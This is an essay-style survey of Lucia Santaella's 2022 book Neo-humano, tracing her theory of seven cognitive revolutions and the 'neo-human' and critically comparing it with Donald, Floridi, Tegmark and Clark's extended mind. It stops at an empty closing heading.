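# Lucia Santaella's "Neo-humano" and the idea of a seventh cognitive revolution

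## Lucia Santaella and the work that led to the book, 1992 to 2021

*Neo-humano*, subtitled *a sétima revolução cognitiva do Sapiens* ("the seventh cognitive revolution of Sapiens"), is a thirteen-chapter book by the Brazilian semiotician Lucia Santaella, published in 2022 by Paulus in São Paulo. CNPq, Brazil's national research council, supported the work with a research productivity grant. Santaella argues that human intelligence has been growing outside the body since prehistory, in languages and in the technologies that record and carry them, and that this growth has passed through seven cognitive revolutions. In her view, the latest, that of data and artificial intelligence, is changing humans so deeply that she proposes a new name for them, "neo-human".

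Paulus has put the detailed table of contents and the ten-page introduction online. Anyone without the book has to follow the rest through Santaella's articles and interviews, or through authors who cite it by page. In the introduction, Santaella tells how she came to her thesis and leaves its defence to the chapters.

Santaella took her doctorate in literary theory at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) in 1973. She is a full professor there in two graduate programmes, one on communication and semiotics and the other on intelligence technologies and digital design. She also directs its Center for Peirce Studies, according to PUC-SP's *Curriculum Síntese Inglês*. Throughout her career she has taught and applied the theory of signs of Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher and logician. The Charles S. Peirce Society in the United States elected her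 president in 2007, according to a short biography by IHU (2022), a Brazilian university institute. In 2021 she became the first holder of the Oscar Sala chair at the University of São Paulo's Institute of Advanced Studies. There she led a study group on "human-technology symbioses", according to IEA-USP's *Integrantes do Grupo de Estudos Simbioses Humano-Tecnologias*. In *Lucia Santaella*, an interview for a journalism journal, Barcelos (2022) credits her with more than fifty books. She told him that she is "very theoretical" and has done few empirical projects, which is relevant to what kind of evidence the thesis has.

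### Five terms

Semiotics is the study of signs. For Peirce, a sign is anything that stands for something else to an interpreter. For example, a weathervane is a sign of the wind's direction to anyone who knows how to read it.

Santaella uses "language" (*linguagem*) to mean any system of signs, including photography, film, music and computer code as well as speech and writing. Cinema helps show why she defines it so broadly. In *Entrevista concedida à Revista IHU online*, an undated interview from around the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011, she remarks that the naked eye cannot see a close-up. People learned to see that way from photography and film.

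"Posthuman" covers a family of theories that question the fixed boundary between humans, machines and other beings. A pacemaker, for example, regulates a person's heartbeat, so a theorist of the posthuman will ask why it counts as external to that person. Santaella herself mentions the pacemaker when she argues that the next technological changes to the body will be almost entirely invisible.

Transhumanism is a programme to overcome human biological limits, including death, through technology. Cryonics companies act on it when they freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. The last chapter of *Neo-humano* opens with a section headed "Posthuman or transhuman?", but in the interview Santaella had used "transhuman" loosely, to refer to the critique of traditional humanism that she finds in Sartre and Heidegger.

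The nonhuman turn is a group of theories that remove humans from the centre and study objects, animals and systems as agents. The French sociologist Bruno Latour gives the well-known example of a speed bump, which slows drivers much as a police officer would, so an account of traffic that includes only people is incomplete. In *Inteligência contínua*, Santaella (2021) takes her list of these theories from the media scholar Richard Grusin. It includes Latour's actor-network theory, animal studies, feminist new materialism and several philosophies of objects.

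### Monod, "Blade Runner" and the first book on media

Santaella tentatively dates the idea to her youth, when she read *Chance and Necessity* by the French biologist and Nobel laureate Jacques Monod. She took from it that nothing fixes the course of life in advance and that the line between nature and artifice was disappearing. Biologists had found that life is a code, and people can manipulate a code once they can decipher it. A few years later she repeatedly watched Ridley Scott's film "Blade Runner" (1982), about manufactured humans, which gave these thoughts an imaginative form. The book and the film led her to the hypothesis that human intelligence is growing outside the biological body, in a process that began with images on cave walls.

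She is recalling this decades later, and she does not explain the steps that lead from the genetic code to cave painting. In the introduction, the earliest printed statement of the hypothesis that she cites is in her 2003 book.

Santaella began with a narrower subject in *Cultura das mídias* ("Media culture"), published in 1992, when few Brazilians used the word *mídias*. In *Da cultura das mídias à cibercultura*, Santaella (2003) admits that she did not then know exactly what she meant by the title. She knew that some new cultural forms followed a different logic from mass culture, but could not yet say what that logic was. Two things helped her work it out: reading *Hybrid Cultures*, by the Argentine-born anthropologist Néstor García Canclini, in 1997, and the growth of the internet. By 2003 she had defined media culture as an intermediate stage between mass culture and digital culture.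 Its technologies and services were the photocopier, the video recorder, the Walkman, the video rental shop and cable television, which let people choose what to watch or hear. In her view, users who had learned to search for what they wanted were ready for the web.

Starting with the 1992 book, Santaella has looked for transitions that other writers overlooked, named them, and placed them in a sequence of cultural eras.

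### The posthuman book of 2003

Santaella picked up the word "posthuman" from the art world. In *Travessias da digitalização*, Santaella (2024) recalls a three-day international meeting of technological artists in São Paulo in 1995, where the participants kept repeating words such as "posthuman", "telepresence" and "robotics". By the end of the decade she was working on the body and its technologies, and in 2003 Paulus published her *Culturas e artes do pós-humano* ("Cultures and arts of the posthuman"), which she described as a kind of second volume to the 1992 book.

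She now divided the history of culture into six formations, the last of them digital, and insisted that a new one joins the earlier ones without eliminating them. She also distrusted explanations that start from media alone, because she saw a medium, whether the vocal tract or a digital network, as only a channel for the signs that shape how people think and feel. She acknowledged a debt to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who wrote that "the medium is the message", but shifted the emphasis from the medium to language.

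The book also contains the growth hypothesis. Leão (2004), a colleague at PUC-SP, reports in her review, *Vastos oceanos, territórios e a bússola*, that Santaella postulates in the ninth of the book's fourteen chapters that "the brain is growing". In the same chapter, Santaella rejects the opposition of human and machine and describes how humans join with "sensory machines", such as the camera, and "brain machines", meaning computers. Leão admired the book and raised no objections, so her review is a better guide to its contents than to the strength of its arguments. It does show that the central idea of *Neo-humano* was in print nearly twenty years earlier.

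Santaella knew that the word "posthuman" disturbed people, who tended to take it to mean that the human was finished. She wrote that she used it "deliberately and strategically" to press readers to think about changes in mind and body down to the molecular level. She was calm about machines, predicting in the 2003 article that they would increasingly resemble humans, and not the other way round. By the 2021 preprint, she was writing that humans have become "literally hybrids" of carbon and silicon. The 2003 article also mentions hybrids, in a passage on the artist Roy Ascott, but presents them as another writer's vision of a possible future.

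### Four kinds of reader

A year later, in *Navegar no ciberespaço* ("Navigating cyberspace", 2004), Santaella turned from eras to individuals. The book came out of one of her rare empirical projects, which studied how people navigated the crude web interfaces of the time and how their perception, gestures and mental operations changed as they learned to do so. She described web users by comparing them with earlier readers, taking "reading" to include images as well as text.

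The contemplative reader reads books. The moving reader reads moving images, as in the cinema. The immersive reader navigates the web from link to link. Soon afterwards Santaella added the ubiquitous reader, who carries a mobile device and can get information anywhere. She told Barcelos that the historian Roger Chartier had independently arrived at the term "immersive reader" at about the same time.

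The typology made it possible to check the hypothesis by watching people use web pages, which is easier than testing a claim about the intelligence of a species over tens of thousands of years. Santaella did not build a larger body of experiments from it. In the 2022 interview she focused on a fifth type, the "precocious reader": babies of 18 to 24 months who use a smartphone skilfully and find what they want.

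Santaella cites the same babies in the 2021 preprint as support for the neo-human. She writes that one need only observe how deftly a toddler works a phone and how desperately it cries when someone takes the phone away. This is weak evidence, because toddlers cry over many confiscated objects, and their skill may owe as much to designers who made touch screens easy to use as to any change in human cognition. She doesn't compare phone use with other tasks or these toddlers with children who have no phones, and separating the two explanations would require at least that.

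### From the posthuman to the nonhuman

In the interview of about 2011, Santaella still defended the posthuman, but on slightly different grounds. When asked in what respect the human had been overcome, she answered that it was a matter of evolution, not overcoming. She also said that technology began in the body, with the vocal apparatus, and that every later technology of language extends that apparatus. On that view, there was never a purely natural human that machines could corrupt.

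In 2012 she and the media scholar Erick Felinto published *O explorador de abismos* ("The explorer of abysses"), on Vilém Flusser and posthumanism. Flusser was a Prague-born philosopher who lived in Brazil for about three decades and wrote about how photographs and other technical images alter thought. Santaella and Felinto also spoke at a Flusser symposium in Natal that year, and *Do conceito à imagem* (Hanke and Ricarte, 2015) includes Santaella's contribution, on how digital culture affects the reading of his work. She returned to Flusser in the third chapter of *Neo-humano*, which covers evolutionary theories of the human. The chapter's longest section is on his "evolutionary anthropology".

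The larger change began in 2015, when she took up object-oriented ontology. Philosophers of this school hold that people, stones and institutions are equally objects, and that none of them exists merely for human use or knowledge. The research led her from the posthuman to the nonhuman. She says she uses the new word because "post" suggests a before and an after, however often one denies it, and because "nonhuman" lets her extend the argument beyond the human-machine pair to ecology and the cosmos. She regards the nonhuman theories as a critical extension of the earlier debates.

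The nonhuman turn was an awkward fit for Santaella because its theorists want to move attention away from humans, while her own hypothesis is about what is happening to human intelligence. Within a few years she had returned to the word "human", adding the prefix "neo".

### The lecture of 2019 and the preprint of 2021

Santaella used both the new name and the number seven in the title of a lecture she gave in Porto Alegre in 2019, at the twelfth symposium of ABCiber, the Brazilian association of cyberculture researchers: "From the posthuman to the neo-human: the seventh communicational-cognitive revolution of sapiens". In August of that year, while she was giving up the term "posthuman", the book biennial in Fortaleza honoured her *Culturas e artes do pós-humano*. She had counted six eras in 2003, but by 2019 she counted seven, because she now treated the culture of data and AI as an era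 of its own.

Two papers by education researchers in Brazil's northeast record part of what the lecture's audience heard. In *O sapiens frente ao colapso ideológico e as revoluções gêmeas*, Silva, Carvalho and Conceição read the lecture alongside the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that AI may make many people economically irrelevant. They took from Santaella the warning that if weak AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, already causes such mischief, one should imagine what strong AI, with general abilities, would do. They also took from her the prospect of algorithms controlling people's lives. In *Educação e cibercultura*, Conceição, Soeira and Schneider drew on the lecture to argue that schools should help people think about the neo-human, since AI will change how humans see themselves and technology will reach into human biology.

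Nearly all of this recurs, often in the same words, in the preprint that Santaella posted on 6 December 2021, so a good part of that text probably comes from the lecture. The preprint also shows that the remark about how humans see themselves is her paraphrase of the physicist Max Tegmark, and that the one about biology comes from the futurist Gerd Leonhard. Silva and colleagues took up the alarm about AI, which she had largely borrowed, but did not use the part that is most her own, the growth of intelligence through languages.

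Santaella wrote *Inteligência contínua* ("Continuous intelligence") for a special issue of the philosophy journal *Trans/Form/Ação* in which Brazilian philosophers presented their own thought. She called it a very brief synthesis of a book then in press under the lecture's main title. Unlike the introduction to *Neo-humano*, it surveys other authors who count revolutions. The economist Klaus Schwab announces a fourth industrial revolution, the philosopher Luciano Floridi a fourth revolution in human development, and Tegmark a third stage of life. Santaella says openly that she collected them to find support for her hypothesis. All of them think that something large is under way, but Schwab counts changes in industrial production and Tegmark's stages depend on how far a living thing can redesign itself, so their numbers don't support her count of seven.

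The preprint came almost a year before ChatGPT, and her examples of AI in it are search engines, data mining, face and voice recognition, and machine translation. When the journal printed the article, as Santaella (2023), in *Inteligência contínua*, she updated the reference to the book to say it had been published, but kept its working title.

By then Paulus had published the book as *Neo-humano*. The title no longer included "From the posthuman", and the revolution, described as "communicational-cognitive" in the lecture and in the preprint's opening, was now "cognitive". Long passages of the preprint, including those on Monod and on cave images, became the introduction with small changes. In an addition that matters for the argument, Santaella distinguishes her theory from that of the British philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that the mind extends into tools and surroundings. She objects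 that his account has nothing to carry the mind across to the device, a role she gives to signs.

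## The seven cognitive revolutions as the 2022 book counts them

*Neo-humano* gives each revolution its own chapter, from orality in chapter 5 to data in chapter 11. Each chapter title pairs a culture with a numbered revolution, as in "Book culture: the third cognitive revolution of Sapiens". In PUC-SP's *Entrevista*, a 2021 interview given as she was finishing the book, Santaella explained that cultural eras correspond to cognitive revolutions. A cultural era is a period in which one means of producing, storing and transmitting language dominates. The cognitive revolution is the change in human thinking that comes with it.

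| Revolution | Approximate dates | Typical technologies | Cognitive change claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orality | Before 50,000 years ago* | The vocal apparatus | Shared memory in speech and myth |
| 2. Writing | From about 3300 BCE*; Greek alphabet from about 800 BCE* | Pictographic, ideographic, hieroglyphic and alphabetic scripts | Memory kept outside the body |
| 3. Printed book | From Gutenberg (about 1450*), for four centuries | Printing press | Theoretical thought |
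| 4. Mass culture | From the 19th century | Telegraph, camera, phonograph, cinema; later radio and television | Amplified sight and hearing, and new ways of thinking in images and sounds |
| 5. Media culture | From about 1980 | Photocopier, video recorder, remote control, cable television | Choosing and searching instead of only receiving |
| 6. Digital culture | From the 1990s | Web, social networks, smartphone | Non-linear search, interaction, constant connection |
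| 7. Data culture | From about 2010–2015 | Sensors, big data, artificial intelligence | Human cognition mixing with AI |

An asterisk (\*) marks a standard historical estimate, not Santaella's own date. The cognitive changes for the first three eras follow the section headings of her chapters, and those for the other four follow her articles and interviews.

### What opens a new era

Santaella starts from the Italian semiotician Umberto Eco's principle that there is no culture without communication and no communication without signs. She adds that no sign exists without a medium to carry it. A new era therefore needs both a new language and the technology that makes it possible. In *Mídia, participação e entretenimento em tempos de convergência*, Santaella (2014) says that a technology of language marks a new era when it introduces new media, creates new social and cultural practices, and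 rearranges the media already in use. By this test, photography and cinema open new eras because they gave people new kinds of signs to think with, while the steam engine does not, however much it changed the economy.

Eras accumulate because signs outlast the equipment that first carried them. Santaella noted in 2003 that papyrus and the telegraph gave way to better devices, but writing survived. She finds traces of scripts older than the alphabet in modern art, typefaces, newspaper layout and web design. She expects the newspaper to keep its language and social function even if it is no longer printed on paper. The newest technology dominates each period without eliminating the others, so the four centuries she gives to book culture cover only the period when the book was dominant. She does not regard the sequence as progress, a word she thinks feeds the ideals of capitalism.

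### From speech to television

Speech comes first because Santaella regards it as the source of human intelligence and of every later language. Her chapter on speech covers the invention of myths, memory in oral societies and the decline of myth. A community without writing depends heavily on what living people remember, and myths make that knowledge easier to remember.

Writing preserved words that would otherwise fade or die with the people who remembered them. Santaella includes all kinds of script in this revolution, but says that the great leap in the West came with the Greek alphabet, whose effects printing then multiplied. Her chapter on the book has a section on "theoretic culture", the Canadian psychologist Merlin Donald's term for thinking that relies on symbols stored outside the head. For example, a reader can go back over a printed proof and find the faulty step, which is much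 harder when the proof is only spoken.

In an interview with Ormaneze (2024), *O que pode a inteligência artificial?*, Santaella says that mass culture grew out of book culture when the industrial revolution brought the telegraph, the typewriter, photography, modern journalism and cinema, soon followed by radio and television. She adds that critics who still held to the values of the book attacked television but spared journalism because it relied on the written word. In the 2014 article, she also describes cinema as the first industrial medium of entertainment, which left information to the newspaper.

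### Media culture as an era of its own

In 2003 Santaella observed that most writers treated cyberculture as a continuation of mass culture. Others divide media into old and new, or mass and post-mass. She thinks both habits hide the 1980s stage she calls media culture.

A mass medium sends one message to everybody at once. To describe what changed, Santaella quotes a 1985 article by F. Sabbah, which she found in the work of the sociologist Manuel Castells. Sabbah wrote that the new audience was still massive but no longer received the same message at the same time. Cable channels addressed particular groups of viewers, and photocopiers let readers take only the useful pages from a book. In later accounts, Santaella adds the remote control to her list of devices. These devices also began to close the gap between information and entertainment media.

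Santaella separates this stage from digital culture partly for technical reasons. In the 1980s different media existed side by side, whereas the computer makes them converge. In digital culture, access also replaces possession, because a person who gives away information still has it. Viewers with a video recorder could choose a film but had little chance to participate, and Santaella says the limits of this freedom became clear only with the internet.

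The distinction is useful to a historian of media, but media culture is harder to accept as a cognitive revolution comparable to writing. Santaella says that the devices "trained" users to look for what they wanted, but she does not, in either article, compare people who had them with people who did not. The 1980s would be a good period for such a study, because video recorders and cable television reached different households at different times.

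### Six eras in 2003, seven in 2022

In her 2003 article, Santaella names the six eras from that year's book: oral, written, printed, mass, media and digital culture. *Networks, Society, and Polis*, an English-language book on mediatization, attributes the same six to her. She knew that six might seem too many, but argued that a shorter list would lose important differences. Going straight from speech to print, for instance, would overlook the rich culture of non-alphabetic writing between them.

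The new era is the era of data. In 2024 Santaella adopted the Brazilian media scholar André Lemos's argument that datafication is absorbing digitization. Digitizing something means putting it into digital form, as when a publisher turns a printed book into an e-book or a device counts a person's steps. Datafication begins when algorithms combine such records with many others to predict and influence what people do. Santaella traces the growth of big-data methods from 2010, says the subject had taken hold in science and business by about 2015, and reports that the amount of data grew twentyfold between 2010 and 2020.

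In the book's introduction, Santaella argues that photography, cinema, radio, television and even the internet mainly extended one kind of intelligence, which she calls "infotainment". With AI, machines began to simulate the attributes of intelligence itself. This would make the latest change different in kind from the arrival of another medium.

The case for a new technology is strong, but her criterion also requires a new language, and it is less obvious what that would be. Cinema has shots and cuts, and writing has scripts. A follower of Peirce could reply that the characteristic signs of data culture are the traces people leave behind. Peirce called a sign an index when a real connection ties it to its object, as when the wind turns a weathervane. A phone's location record works in much the same way, and its owner need not intend to communicate anything. An era dominated by involuntary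 traces would differ from one dominated by messages, and this difference seems a better defence of the seventh era than the volume of data.

Even so, the number seven depends on how Santaella divides the eras. In 2014 she distinguished a "culture of reproducibility", with photography, the newspaper and cinema, from a "culture of diffusion", with radio and television. The 2022 book combines them into one revolution. If she had kept them separate, data culture would be the eighth. Santaella (2007) also reported forecasts that cheap microchips in walls, furniture and cars would make whole environments intelligent. She was therefore already writing about much of what she now assigns to data culture while she still counted six eras.

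### "Cognitive revolution" in Harari and in psychology

Many readers will know the phrase "cognitive revolution" from Harari's *Sapiens*. He uses it for a single event, between about 70,000 and 30,000 years ago, when humans acquired new ways of thinking and communicating. Harari thinks the most important was the ability to talk about things that exist only in shared belief, such as gods and nations, because it let large numbers of strangers cooperate. He calls his later turning points the agricultural and scientific revolutions.

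Santaella's first revolution resembles Harari's cognitive revolution and also includes myth. She then calls six more changes cognitive revolutions, whereas Harari places them in the history that followed his single one. Harari favours the explanation that chance mutations rewired the brain, while Santaella argues that the skull left no room for further growth, so intelligence had to develop outside it. The Brazilian author Morais Junior draws on Harari but is closer to Santaella in describing a "continuous cognitive revolution" in which language and the capacity for fiction keep improving.

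Psychologists use "cognitive revolution" to mean the shift in their field, starting in the 1950s, from behaviourism, which restricted psychology to observable behaviour, to the study of mental processes, often with the computer as a model. Santaella (2023) describes part of this history in *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*. Researchers first treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, which a program could carry out regardless of what the machine was made of. In the 1980s, many turned to artificial neural networks, which were inspired by the brain. Santaella's seven revolutions are supposed to have changed how people think, rather than theories about it. The psychologists' revolution is still relevant to her data culture, because the research she describes led to today's AI.

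### Other authors' counts

Of the schemes Santaella cites, Donald's is the closest to hers. In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991) he describes three transitions. Early humans first learned to communicate by deliberate imitation and gesture, then developed speech and myth, and finally began to store symbols outside the brain. Santaella's book has a section on cultures that prepared the way for orality, which seems to correspond to Donald's first transition, but she does not number it as a revolution. Her first revolution matches his second transition, and her other six fall within his third, since a clay tablet and a data centre both store symbols externally. Donald supports her view that external symbols changed human cognition, but not her claim that this happened in six distinct revolutions.

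Schwab's first industrial revolution is based on water and steam power, the second on electricity and mass production, the third on electronics and automation, and the fourth on the fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies. Speech, writing and the printed book all came before the first of these. His scheme and Santaella's overlap most at the end, where both include AI and connected sensors.

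Tegmark's stages are much broader. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, changes its body and behaviour only by evolving. Life 2.0, which includes humans, can also learn languages and skills within a lifetime. Life 3.0 will be able to redesign its body as well. All seven of Santaella's revolutions would fit inside Life 2.0. In *Inteligência contínua*, Santaella writes that in Tegmark's view humans have already leapt into another type of life, but a few lines later she correctly describes Life 3.0 as still on its way.

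Her summary of Floridi contains a more serious error. She lists his four revolutions as agriculture, writing, separate technologies of energy and information, and information and communication technologies that shape our surroundings. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi associates the four with Copernicus, Darwin, Freud and Turing. Copernicus removed humans from the centre of the universe, and Darwin from their separate place among living things. Freud showed that the mind is not transparent to itself, and Turing that humans are not alone in processing information logically. Santaella appears to have mixed this list with another part of the book, which she reports correctly. There, Floridi divides human development into prehistory, history and "hyperhistory" according to how far societies depend on information technologies.

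The error matters because she says Floridi's criterion is close to her own field of communication. That is true of his three ages but not of his four revolutions, which are changes in how humans understand themselves. The historian Bruce Mazlish, whom she also cites, had proposed a similar series in 1993, in which the fourth change was the loss of the boundary between humans and machines. Floridi and Mazlish both help her with the question of what a human being now is, but neither gives much support to a count of revolutions based on media.

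### Speech, speed and the West

In *Inteligência contínua*, Santaella first says that intelligence has grown outside the skull since the advent of writing, but later traces the beginning of this growth to images on cave walls. Her first cognitive revolution, however, is speech, which leaves no object outside the body. The other 2023 article suggests how she could reconcile these statements. There she argues that speech and gesture are already techniques, but people experience them as natural because they remain part of the body. Abilities move outside the body only with later techniques, as memory does with writing. On this reading, speech was a cognitive revolution that came before external growth and made it possible.

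That answers the objection about speech but not the one about cave images. The oldest known cave images are more than 45,000 years old, while writing is a little over 5,000 years old. Cave images are a language in Santaella's sense and have their own technology of pigment and rock, so by her criterion they should open an era between orality and writing. Her chapter on writing goes back to the symbolic use of body ornament, which suggests that she treats early images as part of the prehistory of writing. Donald's arrangement is simpler on this point because he puts images and writing in the same transition.

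The spacing of the eras raises another doubt. Writing and printing are more than 4,000 years apart, while four of the seven revolutions fall within about two centuries, and the last three begin within about 35 years. Changes in living memory tend to look larger than older ones, so a historian in the year 3000 might well group television, the web and AI into a single era.

But Santaella expects the pace to quicken. Each new language technology joins those already in use, so there are more of them to combine, and she says that the industrial revolution accelerated the process. She also cites Leonhard's view that single inventions drove earlier changes, whereas many technologies are now advancing together. Messias (2023), in *Comentário a "Inteligência contínua"*, argues that the speed of the current change justifies the word "revolution". But speed cannot be the general test, since orality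 and writing took very long to spread. Accelerating invention also does not show that cognition changes at the same rate. Media culture is again the weakest case, because Santaella describes eras as peaks in the growth of externalized intelligence but calls media culture a period of transition.

Santaella is candid about the geographical limit. When she comes to the alphabet in the introduction, she says she will stay in the West because, in the words of the Mexican poet Octavio Paz, Westerners can see the East only through a window frame. But the book's subtitle refers to the whole species. Printers in China were using movable type about four hundred years before Gutenberg, and woodblocks well before that. If printing itself brought about the third revolution, that revolution should have begun in China.

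Santaella could answer this with her 2003 argument that each medium takes on the contradictions of the economy and politics around it, so one invention need not have the same effects everywhere. But then printing alone did not produce the change in thinking, and comparing China with Europe would help show what else was necessary. Place also affects the recent dates. Santaella says her 2024 history follows Brazil's experience of digital technology, and she recalls that people there hardly spoke of AI around 2017. Much of that technology came from elsewhere, and she mentions Brazilian research that studies its use in the Global South as "data neocolonialism".

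## Intelligence outside the body and the meaning of "neo-human"

Santaella calls the growth of human intelligence outside the body "extrasomatization". She recounts its history in the introduction to *Neo-humano* and uses it to make an argument in five steps.

1. A person's memory dies with the brain, and spoken words vanish as soon as the speaker has uttered them.
2. To get round both problems, people put signs into media that last, first as images on cave walls and later as scripts.
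3. The skull left the brain no room to grow, so intelligence grew outside it, in languages. The external part stays joined to the body because people think with the same languages.
4. The camera, the phonograph and the cinema, her "sensory machines", amplified sight and hearing. New forms of cognition arose in the languages that these machines carry.
5. Computers, her "brain machines", brought this growth to its peak. With AI they simulate the attributes of intelligence itself, and she thinks it would be hard to find better proof that human intelligence is growing.

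The first two steps are easy to accept, although the fear of forgetting was probably not the only motive. Most of the earliest clay tablets from Mesopotamia record goods and rations. Officials who had to track property contributed at least as much to the invention of writing as anyone who wanted to keep knowledge from being lost when people died.

The third step is the weakest. Limits on head size may explain why people could not simply grow larger brains, but they do not explain why or when people found another solution. A baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis, and the adult brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. But other apes face limits too and have never invented writing, and *Homo sapiens* had a brain of about the present size for well over 100,000 years before anyone wrote.

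Some of the growth also happens inside the body. In 2010 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of Brazilian and Portuguese adults who had learned to read as children, as adults, or not at all. In those who could read, the visual cortex responded more strongly to writing, and print also activated the areas that process speech. Most of these changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults. This is good evidence for Santaella's view that a technology of language changes cognition, and it is more direct than any she offers in the introduction. But it shows changes in the brain, not intelligence growing outside the body.

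### One sum, four ways

A shopkeeper took in 348, 276 and 189 reais on three days and wants to know the total, which is 813. This example is not Santaella's.

| Method | What moves outside the body | What the shopkeeper still does |
|---|---|---|
| In the head | Nothing | Remembers the numbers and the running total, and applies the rules of addition |
| On paper | The numbers, and the digits to carry from column to column | Applies the rules |
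| With a calculator | The rules as well | Enters the numbers, chooses to add, notices an absurd result |
| With an AI model | Reading the receipts and choosing the calculation | Asks the question, judges the answer and acts on it |

In the last case, the shopkeeper can photograph the receipts and ask how the shop did. Santaella would see this as a difference in kind. Paper stores numbers and a calculator carries out a procedure, but an AI model can also work out which procedure the question requires.

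The example also shows an ambiguity in the claim that human intelligence is growing. A shopkeeper with a calculator gets more sums right than one without. But without the calculator, the same shopkeeper is no better at arithmetic than before, and may be worse for lack of practice, so the growth is in what the person and the device can do together.

### The missing link in Clark's extended mind

Among philosophers, Clark is the closest to Santaella because he also holds that a person and a device can form one thinking system. She objects that his account lacks a link between the two. For her, signs are that link, because only they can exist equally well in a mind and in an external device.

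This objection rests on a view of thought that Santaella (2024) sets out more fully in *Novos dilemas da IA*. She writes that thinking exists only insofar as signs embody it. She draws on the twentieth-century linguists who denied that thought could exist without language, and on semioticians who extended the principle to every kind of sign. If they are right, a thought already consists of signs before a person writes it down, so writing it down doesn't require converting it into a foreign material.

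The best-known example of the extended mind, which Clark published with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998, is a good test of the objection. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

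Written words connect Otto to his notebook, as Santaella would expect. But a telephone directory contains the same address, and nobody would say that Otto believes everything in the directory. Clark and Chalmers therefore add the conditions that Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. More tentatively, they add that he must have accepted the information in the past. Santaella explains how a thought can get onto paper, but in the introduction she offers no comparable test for when a sign on paper belongs to somebody's mind, and without one, every book in a library would be part of every reader's mind.

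Her objection is also hard to reconcile with *Being There*, the 1997 book she cites for Clark's theory. In a chapter called "Language: The Ultimate Artifact", Clark argues that words do more than communicate. Labels, lists and written drafts let people turn problems that brains handle badly into ones that brains handle well. People can also inspect and criticise a thought once they have put it into words. In the 1998 paper, he and Chalmers describe language as a central means of extending thought into the world, a link close to hers.

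Clark still differs from Santaella in regarding language as a complement to a brain that works mainly by recognising and completing patterns. For Santaella, all thinking consists of signs. Clark could point to the 1998 paper's example of people playing the video game Tetris, who rotate a falling block on the screen, seemingly without using language, because that is quicker than rotating it in imagination. A follower of Peirce could reply that the block is an icon, a sign that works by resemblance. But if even the block is a sign, it is hard to think of any tool that people use without signs, and Clark's examples would then contain the link that Santaella says is missing.

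### Can a book be intelligent?

Santaella says there is no agreed definition of intelligence. The one closest to what she means comes from the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who published a history of AI in 2010. In her paraphrase, intelligence is a quality that lets an entity function appropriately and with some foresight in its environment. She concludes that humans, animals and some machines can have it, and that smartphones deserve to be called smart.

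A book does not fit this definition. A fisherman can plan next week's work with a tide table, but the table itself does not act or foresee anything. A calculator barely fits either. A navigation program that detects a traffic jam and finds another route has some claim to intelligence, and an AI agent that revises its plan when a step fails has a stronger one. For most of the history that Santaella tells, from cave walls to television, the definition therefore fits the people who use external signs and not the signs themselves, which brings her back towards Clark's position.

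When a person does better with a book than without one, human intelligence has grown in a reasonable sense. But a machine that functions with foresight on its own is a second intelligent entity, and it may or may not make people more intelligent. Santaella treats AI as the strongest proof that human intelligence has grown, but by Nilsson's definition AI could just as well be a second intelligent entity.

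In *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*, Santaella writes that intelligence is both inside and outside the mind, and that it is collective because people share it through languages and codes. She also agrees with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that AI will amplify human intelligence rather than replace it, as machines amplified physical strength. That would keep AI within the history of human intelligence, but only as long as people keep setting its goals and using its results.

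### From "posthuman" to "neo-human"

Santaella had replaced "posthuman" in her work with "nonhuman", which covered animals, objects and the planet. She still wanted a name for what humans themselves had become among intelligent technologies, and chose "neo-human". In *Humanidade em redes*, the theologian Cunha (2026) summarises pages 305 to 339 of her book, where she explains the choice. By his account, "neo-human" refers to the present stage of the transformation that theorists of the posthuman had described, and it doesn't differ substantially from "posthuman".

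She describes this as a change in the "ontology" of the human, meaning what a human is. In the introduction she avoids looking for a timeless essence, and borrows a joke that Latour took from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Heidegger wrote that human existence is "thrown" into the world, and Sloterdijk asked about the temperature there, the colour of the walls and the cost of the air conditioning. Santaella asks practical questions about media, and tries to find out what humans are by examining the equipment they think with.

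In *Inteligência contínua*, Santaella expects the present era to become known for mixing human cognition with AI and with biotechnological additions to the body. In the interview from about 2011, Santaella used the word "biocybernetic" for a body whose senses and mental abilities technology has invisibly altered.

According to Cunha, Santaella regards the transfer of minds to machines, and immortality by that route, as fiction, because organisms die. She also sees consciousness, meaning a singular inner life that nobody can pass on to anyone else, as remaining human, so machines cannot fully equal people. In her view, humans remain human, and only the definition of what that involves needs to change.

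This separation of intelligence from consciousness is important to the thesis. Intelligence can grow outside the body because people can share it through signs, while each person's inner life stays within that person. But it is difficult to show that machines have no inner life. Santaella wrote in 2023 that consciousness, being interior, is hard to detect even in other animals. By the same reasoning it would be hard to rule out in a machine, yet in the same article she says that machines feel nothing. She needs a further argument, perhaps from the metabolism and hormones she lists among the differences between people and AI.

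Another difficulty is explaining why humans should get a new name only at the seventh revolution. If writing changed cognition as deeply as she believes, the first scribes were neo-human too. She may accept this, since a section of her last chapter is titled "Many humanities in palimpsest". A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through the new. If she sees humanity this way, "neo-human" is a relative term like "modern", and later generations will need another term.

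The final section introduces another coinage, "fibiogital". *Uma fé entre tantas fés* (Cabral and Aragão, 2024) quotes Santaella's explanation from page 333. She started with "figital", a blend of the Portuguese words for "physical" and "digital" that she credits to Silvio Meira, and inserted "bio" for "biological". She admits that the result does not sound as harmonious as it should. An insulin pump that reads a patient's blood sugar from a sensor and calculates the next dose would be an example. Cabral and Aragão use the word for the being that transhumanists long for, free of disease and with a much longer life. In the passage they quote, however, Santaella describes only the convergence of the physical, the biological and the digital, and she does not share the transhumanist hope of escaping death.

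### Toddlers and connected devices

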